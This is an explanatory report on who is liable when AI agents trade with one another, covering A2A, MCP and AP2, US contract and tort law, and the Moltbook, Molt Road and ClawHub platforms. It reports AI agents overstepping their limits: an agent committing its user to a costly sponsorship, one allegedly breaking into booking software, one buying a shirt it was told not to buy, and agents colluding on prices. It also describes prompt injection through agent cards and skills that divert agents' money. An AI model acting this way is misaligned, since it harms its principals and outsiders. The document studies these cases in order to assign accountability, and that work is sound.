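# Who bears responsibility for harms in agent-to-agent marketplaces and protocols

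## How AI agents trade with one another and who stands behind each trade

In agent-to-agent commerce, AI agents act for both the buyer and the seller. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as searching, negotiating or paying, without approval of each step. The person or company it acts for is its principal. Agents from different makers can deal with one another because they follow common protocols, which are published rules for exchanging messages or payments. Companies also run registries, marketplaces and payment services that agents use to find sellers and pay bills.

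When such a trade causes harm, the injured person can try to hold responsible the principals, the companies that supplied the agents, or the intermediaries whose systems the trade passed through. Many intermediaries will say they are neutral conduits that only carried what others sent. Online platforms, bookmakers, payment processors and stock exchanges made similar claims long before AI agents existed, with mixed success.

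A person still approves much of this commerce. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 so that its agents could pay merchants, but the user must still approve every purchase (Wagman, 2026, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*). Visa, the card network, also expected most agent purchases to end at first with a request for the buyer's approval, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Wagman expects this step to disappear, because an agent that asks every time only makes checkout faster. Outside shopping, agents already hand work to one another in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

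### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a user planning a wedding tells a shopping agent to hire 200 folding chairs for a Saturday in June, with delivery, for no more than $900. The user is the principal. The company that supplies the agent is the agent provider. It may have built the underlying model itself, or it may use one from a separate model developer.

The agent looks up the date and the address, and then it has to find a seller. It can query a registry, which is a directory of other agents. The registry's operator, meaning whoever runs the live service, decides which sellers to list and in what order. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an IETF draft survey of such methods, explains that an agent can make this kind of query in the middle of a task, when a new need comes up. The user may never have heard of the registry or of the hire company the agent finds there.

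The hire company is the merchant, and its own agent asks $1,000 for Saturday delivery of the chairs, then offers $900 for Friday. The shopping agent accepts and presents a mandate, a signed digital record of what the principal authorised. A payment firm then moves the money. AP2 and x402 are two protocols for this last step. Each party has seen a different part of the trade and had different means of stopping it.

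| Party | What it can usually see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Its own instruction and whatever the agent reports back | Can set limits, refuse approval or dispute the charge |
| Agent provider | The user's conversation with the agent, and the messages its agent sends and receives | Can halt its own agent or make it ask first |
| Model developer | The text that reaches the model, if it hosts the model; nothing, if the provider runs its own copy | Can train the model to refuse, or cut off a customer |
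| Protocol steward (the body that maintains the protocol) | No traffic at all | No single trade; it can only change the next version of the rules |
| Operator of a registry or marketplace | Listings and searches, and the bargaining too if messages cross its servers | Can delist a seller, suspend an account or block a message |
| Payment firm | Payer, payee, amount and perhaps the mandate | Can refuse, freeze or sometimes reverse the payment |
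| Merchant | The buyer's messages and its own agent's work | Can decline, cancel or refund |

The agent provider sees the most of the trade because it has both the user's words and the seller's offers, but it cannot tell how the seller's agent arrived at those offers. The payment firm has the most control over the trade but knows little about the reasons for it. To the firm, a $900 payment for chairs looks the same whether agreeing to Friday delivery was a sensible compromise or a mistake.

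### Writing the rules, running the service, holding the money

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers communication between an agent and its tools, such as a calendar, a database or a shop's order form. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The maker of a tool runs a server that describes what the tool does in words the model can read. The application that houses the agent, known as the host, passes the model's requests to that server and brings back the results. A dishonest server can supply false descriptions. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, developers should therefore distrust descriptions unless they come from a trusted server, and hosts must get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. But MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level",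 so enforcement depends on the people who build the hosts.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) handles communication between agents. Google released it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An agent card is a file, normally at a fixed address on the agent's website, that gives the agent's identity, its abilities, and how to reach it and log in. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier, a history and a state such as "working", "completed" or "input required". Messages carry text and data, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. In the wedding example, the shopping agent reads the hire company's card and opens a task for 200 chairs. The task can then wait in the "input required" state until the shopping agent answers the offer of Friday delivery. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the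 buyer's side cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan.

A2A largely leaves registries to whoever wants to run one. The A2A Project's 2025 documentation mentions public marketplaces of agents as a possibility but defines no standard registry interface, and the Linux Foundation still had registry work on its roadmap in 2026. Each operator therefore sets its own rules for admitting, ranking and expelling agents.

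Writing a protocol, running a service on it and holding the money are different jobs, though one company can do several of them. The steward of A2A is now the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts and which describes itself as a "neutral home" for such standards. Google listed "neutral governance" among its aims when it gave the protocol away. Neutrality here means that no single vendor controls the text, which matters because more than 150 organisations, some of them direct competitors, back the standard. It doesn't affect how a company behaves once it runs a marketplace with accounts, servers and an off switch. A company that holds the money can also refuse or freeze a payment. Google wrote A2A, offers cloud hosting for agents that use it, and is extending it into payments with PayPal, so a claim that is true of Google as the specification's author may not be true of it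 as a host.

### What can go wrong

The most familiar harm is fraud by a counterparty, in which the hire company does not exist and the buyer loses the $900. Agents are exposed because the seller writes its own card, and a buyer's agent reads the skills on that card when deciding where to send work. Ghumare likens the examples on the card to product copy. The victim will complain when the chairs don't arrive, and the registry or the payment firm may already have heard from earlier victims.

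An agent can also make mistakes when dealing with an honest seller. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) cites a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a more expensive case, drawing on reporting by the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Wagman imagines an agent that is given a $5,000 holiday budget and books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorised the payments and the merchants delivered what the agent ordered, so the usual grounds for disputing a card charge don't apply well. Payment records help only in part. Google's AP2 can show what information each participant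 had, but according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), it doesn't help when the agent buys something the user did not approve.

When one agent manipulates another, the resulting charge can look the same on a bank statement as a mistake. The crude form is prompt injection, in which someone plants text where an agent will read it to make the agent obey someone other than its principal. An agent card or an offer could carry such text. In Wagman's holiday example, the airline's agent does something milder. It makes a counteroffer that drops the checked bags without saying so, and the user's agent accepts. Human sellers do this too, and it is hard to say where sharp bargaining becomes manipulation when the other side is software with predictable weaknesses. An agent's own provider can also steer it against the user's interests. Riedl and Desai describe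 an agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys it at the higher price because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

When agents trade illegal goods, no party to the trade has a reason to complain. Riedl and Desai expect safety training to make many agents refuse such trades, but a determined user can run a model without that training on a private machine. There is then no separate agent provider to object, so only the marketplace and the payment firm remain to check the trade.

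PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent, told to find the lowest price, that colludes with other buyers' agents by agreeing on the most they will pay suppliers. The company that deployed it could face antitrust scrutiny, and then a separate dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement. Each purchase may look ordinary because the collusion shows only across many buyers, and a marketplace operator may be the only party that sees enough trades to detect it.

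Some losses fall on people who never joined the market. An Australian used an agent to seek a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Yao recounts a software maintainer's report that a coding agent published a personal attack on him after its code was rejected. The person who ran the agent had reportedly given it wide freedom and had not read the post. Victims like these have no contract with anyone in the chain and no card payment to reverse.

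### Whose act it is in law

An AI agent is not a legal person. Nobody can sue it or collect from it, so the law attributes its acts to people and companies. Contract law determines whether the principal, the person or company the agent acts for, must honour a bargain. Compensation for injury falls mostly under tort, the law of civil wrongs.

In most of the United States, the starting point for contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as, roughly, a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* considers this definition broad enough to cover today's shopping agents. Section 14, which is Massachusetts law (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), allows two electronic agents to form a contract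 "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The law firm Proskauer points to the official commentary, which treats the program as a tool and holds whoever employs it responsible for the results, so the wedding couple would be bound by the contract to hire chairs for Friday.

The commentary also traces the necessary human intention to the "programming and use of the machine". That worked well enough when a company wrote its own ordering software. But as Proskauer observes, a customer using a shopping agent relies on software that the developer programmed and may have steered toward a favoured shop.

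Section 14 leaves the rest of contract law in place, including the rules on mistake. Section 10 adds a right to cancel for an individual who makes an error while dealing with *another* person's electronic agent, if that agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum presents this right as a significant protection for people whose agents buy the wrong thing, but the wording covers only errors the individual makes. When two agents deal with each other and one makes an error, the outcome depends on any error-checking procedure the parties had agreed on, and otherwise on their contract and the general law of mistake.

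None of this makes the agent provider pay. A user with an unwanted contract has to pursue the provider separately, and the terms of service make that harder. Proskauer found that the terms for early agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and required the user to cover claims arising from its use. A court may refuse to enforce the harshest of these terms. The user also can't recover the loss from the software itself, as they could from a human agent. In Riedl and Desai's example, a human agent who has authority to spend $100 on a delivery and spends $150 owes the $50 difference. In June 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* listed who bears the loss from a wrong purchase as an unresolved question, and in November Wagman wrote that no rule decides it.

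California generally holds people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316). The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the bill's signing in October 2025, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may no longer argue that it caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law creates no new liability, and a plaintiff must still prove a case. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, on AI makers. Defendants also keep their other defences, including evidence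 on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

Comparative fault is the defence that matters to an intermediary. A company that only relays messages has arguably not developed, modified or used the AI that caused the harm, in which case AB 316 does not apply to it. Even if AB 316 does apply, the company does not need the argument the statute forbids. It will argue instead that somebody else's agent caused the harm, which the statute still allows.

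### Where attribution runs out

Attribution helps only if the injured party can find the principal and the principal can pay. The Davos organisers knew who Heyneman was, but he told them he could not afford the sponsorship. They threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Agency law encourages a human agent to disclose the principal so that the other side can decide whether to deal. Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has neglected the equivalent for software. The stable version of A2A added signed agent cards, which let a reader verify that a card comes from the holder of a particular cryptographic key, but the key does not provide an address for serving a lawsuit or show that the holder can pay damages.

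Finding who is responsible takes longer when agents delegate to other agents. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers an agent from company X that hands work to an agent from company Y, which calls a third from company Z, with the harm arising from the combination. Product liability covers manufacturers that assemble goods from other firms' components, but it assumes that somebody chose the components in advance, and no human chose these three agents. An employer's liability for employees depends on finding the principal who authorised the act. AB 316's wording removes the autonomy defence from every company that developed, modified or used the AI in question, although Srinivasan also objects that the statute does not specify which of the three companies loses it. The harder problem is that each company can still blame the other two, and a court needs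 evidence to divide the fault.

That evidence may not exist. Srinivasan describes exchanges between agents as typically opaque, unlogged and difficult to reconstruct, whereas the Agentic AI Foundation calls an A2A exchange "structured, observable". Both can be true, because A2A gives each task an identifier and a history that either side can record, but what the other agent did inside its own process stays hidden. A company that expects lawsuits may prefer to keep fewer records. Yao would make the interaction log the main evidence in such cases, because it can show where the agent departed from its instructions. The wedding couple would need a log to prove that nobody told them about Friday, since otherwise they have only a booking and a charge.

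### The neutral-conduit claim

When the principal can't be found and there is little record of the trade, the intermediary is often the only defendant that is easy to find and able to pay. It argues that being easy to find doesn't put it at fault, because it did not write the instruction, train the model or set the price. It adds that the people who did those things can take more care, and that they will take less if someone else covers the loss.

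The marketplace operator also could not have known whether the user wanted Friday delivery, because the agent's message accepting it would be the same either way. The user's wishes were in a private conversation with the shopping agent. To check them, an operator would have to read the instructions on both sides, including the most each buyer is willing to pay. Honest traders have good reason not to want a marketplace to hold that information, which would be very valuable to anyone trying to rig prices. Operators would have to monitor every user to catch a few, and the cost would be hardest on small operators, leaving the business to the few companies that could afford it.

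A protocol steward has a further argument against being held responsible, because it cannot inspect traffic or stop trades, and strangers can use its specification without asking. Holding it responsible for their trades would be like holding the inventor of the invoice responsible for false invoices. Competitors use a common standard because its steward does not judge their individual dealings. A steward with a duty to judge them would soon have fewer users and would see no more of the harm than before. An operator that ranks sellers for a fee, or a payment firm that can freeze money in transit, cannot make this argument.

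## Moltbook and Molt Road, two platforms built for agents

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum that reserves posting, commenting and voting for AI agents while people watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on January 28, 2026. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers and connect to their email and chat accounts. Schlicht described what he wanted and an AI wrote all the site's code. Five days after he began work, Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents and more than 124,000 posts, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*.

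Moltbook's operator has much of the same control over users as a marketplace operator, although Moltbook is not a marketplace. The operator can suspend accounts and delete posts, and it keeps a score, called karma, for each agent.

### The open database

On January 31 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the exposed data included about 1.5 million agent keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained keys to accounts at other companies, such as OpenAI. Anyone with an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent. A stranger could also have reached thousands of agents by adding a prompt injection to an existing post.

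Wiz first wrote to Moltbook at 21:48 UTC. The site closed the last gap at 01:00, a little over three hours later, after several rounds of repairs that each exposed another problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the data before then. If someone had, the victims would have had a claim against Moltbook for its own carelessness. This would be primary liability, and Moltbook could not avoid it by arguing that it was a neutral conduit, because Moltbook itself, rather than a user, left the database open.

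The database also cast doubt on the membership figures, because it showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Nothing stopped one person from registering agents in bulk or from posting by hand while posing as an agent. Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli of Wiz, who concluded that the site was largely people running "fleets of bots". Permiso Security's *Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem* puts the realistic number of agents at 10,000 to 15,000 but doesn't explain the estimate. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people had also staged some of the most widely shared posts, including one in which an agent seemed to urge others to invent a secret language.

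These doubts also make responsibility harder to assign. Someone harmed by a Moltbook post could not tell whether a program had produced it unprompted or a person had typed it, and in early February the operator could not tell either. Later that month Moltbook added a puzzle meant to keep humans from posting. By June it claimed that about 207,000 of its 2.9 million registered agents had verified human owners.

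### Two terms of service

Meta announced on March 10 that it was buying Moltbook, and it hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr. DW reported that the companies did not disclose the price. Within days the site had new terms of service, according to March 16 press reports cited by DigitalToday.

Shapiro (2026), in *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, compares Moltbook's original terms with the new ones. The original terms, a list of five rules, made agents responsible for the content they posted and expected their owners to monitor and manage them. The new terms give agents no "legal eligibility" and make each user "solely responsible for your AI agents and any actions or omissions". This clause applies "whether they act autonomously or otherwise" (AIChief, *Moltbook's New AI Rules*).

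The first version placed responsibility on the agent, which nobody can sue. An injured person would have had to ignore that rule and sue the owner under ordinary law. The owner's responsibility to monitor the agent was more useful to a victim, who could have cited it as evidence of what a careful owner would do.

Meta can rely on the second version against a user when it suspends him over an agent's posts, or as a defence if he sues because his own agent got him into trouble on the site. It might also help Meta recover from the user any damages it had to pay someone else, although companies usually write a separate indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses) for that. In California, the part about autonomy adds little because AB 316 already stops people who use an AI from blaming its autonomy. Moltbook accepts users from age 13, and the clause is weakest against minors because they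 can generally cancel their contracts in the United States.

An outsider is in a different position because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose an agent on Moltbook falsely accuses a restaurant of poisoning its customers. The restaurant's owner has never opened an account, so she has not given up any claim. She can sue both the agent's owner and Meta for defamation. Meta may well win, but it would have to rely on the law on hosts of other people's content. Its agreement with the agent's owner can settle how the two of them share a loss, but it can't reduce what either of them owes her.

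Now suppose a stranger had used one of the exposed keys to post the accusation. Read literally, the March clause would make the user responsible for a post that only the operator's mistake had made possible. American courts tend to read such clauses narrowly when a company uses them to avoid liability for its own negligence, so the user would have a reasonable argument against it. The restaurant could sue the operator directly for leaving the keys exposed, without needing that argument.

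The user may also be hard to find, because people sign up with an account on the social network X, which may not show their real name. The restaurant would probably need Meta's records to identify the person Meta's terms hold responsible.

### Molt Road

Moltbook let agents post what they chose, while Molt Road, which appeared at the end of January, was a black market for them. Its creator first named it Open Road and described it as "Silk Road but for agents", after the darknet market whose founder was convicted by a US jury. *Molt Road and the Automation of Underground Marketplaces* (Cardiet, 2026), by a research manager at the security company Vectra AI, gives the fullest account of the site.

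One developer built the site in under a week. Agents registered through its software, traded services and collected rewards for jobs, while humans could only watch. The first version had categories for substances, contraband, weapons and documents. Agents could find listings for leaked training data, forged credentials and collections of jailbreak prompts, which get a model to ignore its safety rules. By early February the site showed dozens of agents and a record of completed trades.

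Within days of outsiders noticing the site, its categories had become services, consulting, development, content and "other", and the listings had disappeared. The escrow and reputation systems stayed. Meanwhile, the creator talked publicly about replacing play credits with real payments so that traders would have "skin in the game".

On February 8 a post on Moltbook claimed that Molt Road had a serious accounting flaw, in which the site recorded deposits correctly but sometimes logged a withdrawal as failed after the tokens had left its treasury. The person who reported the flaw claimed to have contacted the team, received no answer and moved the remaining funds to protect them. Molt Road had not confirmed any of this when Cardiet wrote, and the losses appeared small. The next day the site came back as a game without tokens or wallets, in which agents collect items and rise through criminal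 ranks.

The operator made several choices that went well beyond carrying messages.

| Design choice | Would a neutral conduit make it? |
|---|---|
| Agents register and deal with one another through the site | Yes, since any relay needs this |
| The site keeps reputation scores | Perhaps, if it only adds up what traders report about each other |
| The site holds payments in escrow until the seller delivers | No, because somebody must decide what counts as delivery |
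| The site opens with categories for contraband and weapons | No, because the operator has chosen the goods |
| Daily quests encourage sales and riskier categories | No, because the operator is asking for the trades |
| The rebuilt game releases new items every 15 minutes | No, because the operator now supplies the goods itself |

Escrow alone is not a sign of bad intent, since lawful marketplaces use it to protect buyers from sellers who never deliver. But an operator that holds the money has to get involved in the trade. One commenter asked who would decide a dispute over code that worked but ran inefficiently, and settling such a dispute requires someone to examine the code. The categories and quests are harder to defend, because users did not write them and they are evidence of which trades the operator wanted. The relabelling also shows that one developer could change what the market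 offered within days.

The operator's best defence is that the trade wasn't real, since at launch the site described its credits as fake and its listings as role-play. This is believable for drugs and weapons, which a chat program can't ship. It is less convincing for goods made of text, such as jailbreak prompts, which work just as well when bought with fake credits. The February 8 report, if accurate, also weakens the defence, because it means the site had begun to hold tokens that someone thought worth rescuing.

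Hudson Rock's *The Autonomous Adversary* (2026) treats the listings as real crime. The company, which tracks stolen passwords, wrote on February 1 that agents on Molt Road were trading access to corporate networks and using ransomware proceeds to buy undisclosed software flaws. Its evidence from the site is a picture of the listings, and it does not document a completed sale, a victim or a ransom that an agent spent there. The article also accepts Moltbook's count of nearly 900,000 active agents, although Wiz's findings make such figures very doubtful. Cardiet is more careful and calls Molt Road a prototype, though Vectra, like Hudson Rock, sells protection against the threats it describes. There is evidence that the site advertised illegal goods and rewarded agents for trading in them, but no proof that anyone delivered such goods.

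### ClawHub

The evidence of harmful goods is much stronger for ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons. These add-ons, called skills, are packages of instructions and sometimes code that give an agent a new ability, such as summarising videos. A skill runs with whatever access the agent has, which may include its owner's email and files.

VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with an account more than a week old on GitHub, the code-sharing site, could publish a skill on ClawHub. According to Secure Blink's timeline, attackers uploaded the first wave of malicious skills between January 27 and 29. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, then audited all 2,857 skills on the market with the help of his own OpenClaw agent. Koi (2026) found 341 of them malicious, 335 apparently from a single campaign, and gave ClawHub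 the full list for removal.

Koi, an outside firm with no access to ClawHub's internal records, checked the whole market in about two days, which counts against the usual objection about cost. Koi doubted that manual review could keep up with a market of that size, but some warning signs were visible without reading code. VPN Central reports a higher count of 1,184 malicious packages from only 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677.

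VPN Central found that many of the packages stayed available after the first takedowns. Two malicious skills were still live when Permiso Security studied the market. They had 377 downloads between them, although a download doesn't prove that a skill did damage.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded on February 2 or 3 by adding a button for users to report suspicious skills. On February 7, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, the project announced that it would scan every skill on publication with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. The system automatically approves skills that the scan finds harmless, blocks those it finds malicious, and leaves doubtful ones available with a warning. It rescans every skill daily. OpenClaw admitted that scanning would miss skills that told an agent in ordinary language to do something harmful. By February 16 the market had grown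 to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824.

Permiso Security and Koi studied the market before scanning began or soon after. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, looked at it from February to May and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Another security firm, JFrog, had publicly exposed one of them in March, but in mid-May anyone could still download it, and its page showed that it had passed its checks. The operator can hardly argue that nobody could have known about that skill. ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

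Two of the five caused harm through their instructions to agents about money. One drew agents' cryptocurrency into a scheme to profit from later buyers of a token. The other posed as a financial adviser and sent users to products that paid its publisher a commission. A virus scanner is unlikely to flag a commission link, and the user sees only a recommendation. On June 1 ClawHub announced a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, which will run its own analysis tool on every skill and help document what each one does. An accurate description that disclosed the commissions would help a user choosing a financial adviser more than a clean virus scan would.

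## AP2 and x402, two payment protocols for agents

A merchant that receives an order from an agent needs a way to know that the agent's user wants to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, supplies signed records that the merchant and the payment firms check before money moves. x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, lets an agent pay for a web page, a piece of data or another agent's work when requesting it, usually with a digital currency tied to the dollar. A user who pays by card under AP2 can still dispute the charge with the bank, whereas an x402 payment is final.

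### Who signs and who checks in AP2

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order. The merchant sells them, and a merchant payment processor collects the money. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and decides whether this agent may use them. The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves what the agent proposes. One company may fill several or all of these roles, and it takes on the duties of each role it fills.

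The trusted surface must not rely on a language model. Whoever checks a mandate must also use ordinary, predictable code, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. An agent compromised by a prompt injection can still ask for the wrong goods, but it should not be able to forge the user's approval or get the merchant's software to skip a check.

Each purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may place a particular order. The payment mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor that the agent may pay for it. The merchant signs the order first, which commits the merchant to the items and the price. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order, then ties both mandates to that order.

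A user who is present sees the final order and signs both the checkout mandate and the payment mandate. A user who will be absent signs "open" mandates in advance, which set limits such as a maximum price and name the agent's own cryptographic key. When the agent finds something to buy, it fills in the details and signs "closed" mandates with that key. The merchant must check the order against the limits in the open checkout mandate, and the credential provider must check the payment against those in the open payment mandate before releasing payment details. Each sees only the limits it needs. The processor checks that the payment details are meant for this order. Receipts record whether the merchant and the processor accepted the purchase.

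Version 0.2 also lets these companies rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential. This may be easier for users, who don't have to look after a key. But the proof that the user approved the purchase then depends on the agent provider, which may be the company the user blames for a mistake.

### Two concert tickets

The first version of AP2 gives the example of a user who wants two tickets to a July concert in Las Vegas, bought from a named merchant as soon as they go on sale. The user has a budget of $1,000 and wants seats as close to the main stage as possible. The agent repeats the request as it understands it. The user confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check, signs, and can then leave the rest to the agent. That version called the signed record an intent mandate, and version 0.2 uses the open mandates instead.

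When the tickets go on sale, the merchant has three kinds of seat that fit the request. It can call the user back to choose and sign for the exact seats, or it can sell the cheapest tickets that meet the criteria. The first version leaves this choice to merchants, on the assumption that they will weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers. The cheapest seats are within the user's budget but may be far from the stage.

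Now suppose the agent agrees to pay $1,300. Under version 0.2 the purchase should fail, because the credential provider must check the amount against the user's limit and refuse. If the checkout mandate also contains the limit, the merchant must refuse too. But suppose both skip the check and the payment goes through. The user would then have the following records.

| Record | Who signs or issues it | What it proves about the $1,300 purchase |
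|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | User | The user allowed this agent to spend no more than $1,000 on two tickets |
| Order | Merchant | The merchant offered these seats at $1,300 |
| Closed mandates | Shopping agent | The holder of the agent's key accepted the order and the price |
| Checkout receipt | Merchant | The merchant accepted the agent's authority to buy |
| Payment receipt | Merchant payment processor | The processor accepted the payment |

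The user can use these records to show that the agent went over the limit, and as evidence against the companies that should have stopped the payment. Cardholders usually have less evidence than this in a dispute. The records don't show why the agent overspent, so the user would need the provider's own logs to find out.

If the user was instead present and approved the $1,300 order without reading the total, the signature proves approval, and the user will probably lose the dispute.

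An agent can also overspend by making several purchases that are each valid on their own. If the user had allowed any seller, the agent might use the same open mandates to buy a pair of tickets for $900 from one seller and another pair for $900 from a second. Each order is within the limit. AP2 forbids an agent to present the open mandates again unless the first attempt was rejected, but this rule only works if the agent follows it, and in this case the agent has not. Neither seller can see the other's sale. The credential provider handles both payments, so it is in the best position to notice the second one.

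### Evidence without a rule on who pays

The first version of AP2 includes a table of six disputes: a user falsely denies a purchase, a thief takes over an account and shops with its agent, an agent picks the wrong item and the user approves it, an agent picks the wrong item without the user's approval, a merchant never delivers, and an attacker alters a payment on its way. The text before the table describes it as an outline of how liability could be allocated, but the table lists only the evidence for each case. For example, if the user wanted red shoes but approved the blue ones the agent chose, the evidence is the signed cart with the blue shoes in it. AP2 calls the table "a helpful guide, not a binding contract of any kind" because each payment network will write its own liability rules.

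Under one of AP2's principles, a user, a merchant or an issuer (the bank that issued the card) should be accountable in the vast majority of cases. An AI agent should be accountable only if it made an important decision wrongly, as when a fraudster has taken over its account. Nobody can sue an agent, so this exception presumably means the agent provider, although the principle does not name it. The omission matters because the provider is best able to fix an agent that misreads budgets. Google, which wrote AP2, also supplies agents, and Wagman expects private standards to be weak on liability because every company involved in writing them would prefer the loss to fall on another.

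Version 0.2 leaves more of this to others. It can provide evidence of what the user and each company saw, but it doesn't cover how anyone should use that evidence to settle a dispute, how long companies must keep the records, or how a user or a bank can get them. The shopping agent and the merchant are the two parties that may be able to supply the checkout mandate, and in many disputes they will also be the ones under suspicion. The specification says that an automatic way to retrieve the mandate would be very useful.

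AP2 also leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope. If a general assistant passes the concert request to an agent that specialises in tickets, the user's open mandates name the assistant's key, not the specialist's. The two providers can invent their own way to pass on the authority, but merchants don't yet have a standard way to check it. Srinivasan described the same problem with agents from three companies.

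AP2 also helps little when the agent keeps to its limits and still buys the wrong thing. Suppose it pays $980 for two seats at the back of the arena when seats near the stage were on sale for $990. The user authorised the payment, the merchant delivered the tickets and every check succeeded. In principle someone could prove the mistake, since the merchant knows which seats were available at that moment. But the mandates and receipts describe only the order the agent chose.

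Developers can add new kinds of limit to version 0.2 if they supply a way to test each one. A ticket seller could define "within ten rows of the stage", but nobody can write a reliable test for "good seats". Wagman wants mandates to include the user's priorities and the conditions under which the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". This would prevent some bad purchases, but users would have to foresee, when giving the instruction, what could go wrong, and most people delegate shopping to avoid thinking about it that much.

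A mandate would help more in a case that Fortune published in August. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a valid order from the user's account, the agent provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet none connects the charge to the instruction. A merchant that required an AP2 mandate should have refused the order, because the user never signed one. But an agent can often log in to a shop with a general permission its user gave weeks earlier, and a shop that accepts it may never ask for a mandate. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep records but would not expressly require records that connect across companies.

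Wagman would decide in advance who bears such losses, for example by assigning them to the party that can prevent them most cheaply. When the card industry introduced chip cards, it similarly made whichever party had not adopted the chip pay for certain counterfeit fraud. A network could make a merchant pay for an agent's overspending if the merchant had not checked the mandate. This rule would cover the $1,300 tickets but not the seats at the back, where everyone performed the required checks.

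### What OpenAI, Visa and American Express promise

ChatGPT Wallet is an example of the simpler case, in which the user is present. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of the purchase. The card network issues a substitute card number, called a token, so neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real one. The service began with ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

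OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises that users keep their existing card protections "for eligible disputes", such as those over a defective item. Merchants still handle delivery, returns and customer service. The merchant and the card issuer therefore provide the protection, while OpenAI contributes the approval screen and the record it creates. That record helps a user whose agent bought something without approval, but hurts one who approved flights for the wrong weekend.

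OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate whole purchases by setting spending limits, categories of goods or time periods in advance. The approval record will then describe those limits instead of a basket of goods, and disputes like the one over the concert seats will become more likely. Wagman says OpenAI does not take a cut of Wallet transactions at launch, so it has no commission-based reason to prefer one seller, but warns that this could change.

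Merchants face the opposite risk of turning away legitimate agents. Many shops have spent years blocking automated checkouts, and their fraud systems may decline a purchase that the user has approved. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, reports that OpenAI asks shops to recognise a type of signed request that identifies an agent. An intermediary with a duty to stop suspicious purchases would also have to consider this risk, since strict filters block innocent customers too.

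Visa plans to handle disputes over agent purchases with essentially the same rules as for any other payment. Jack Forestell, a senior Visa executive, said the two questions are whether the consumer intended to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly, American Bazaar reported. He added that the approach might change if both answers are yes but something still went wrong. The seats at the back of the arena are such a case, and the two questions cannot settle it. Visa is also modifying its tokens and the data it captures about agent purchases to prevent such problems, Forestell said in Fortune's June report. Better data may prevent some of these losses, but Visa would still need a rule on who pays for the rest.

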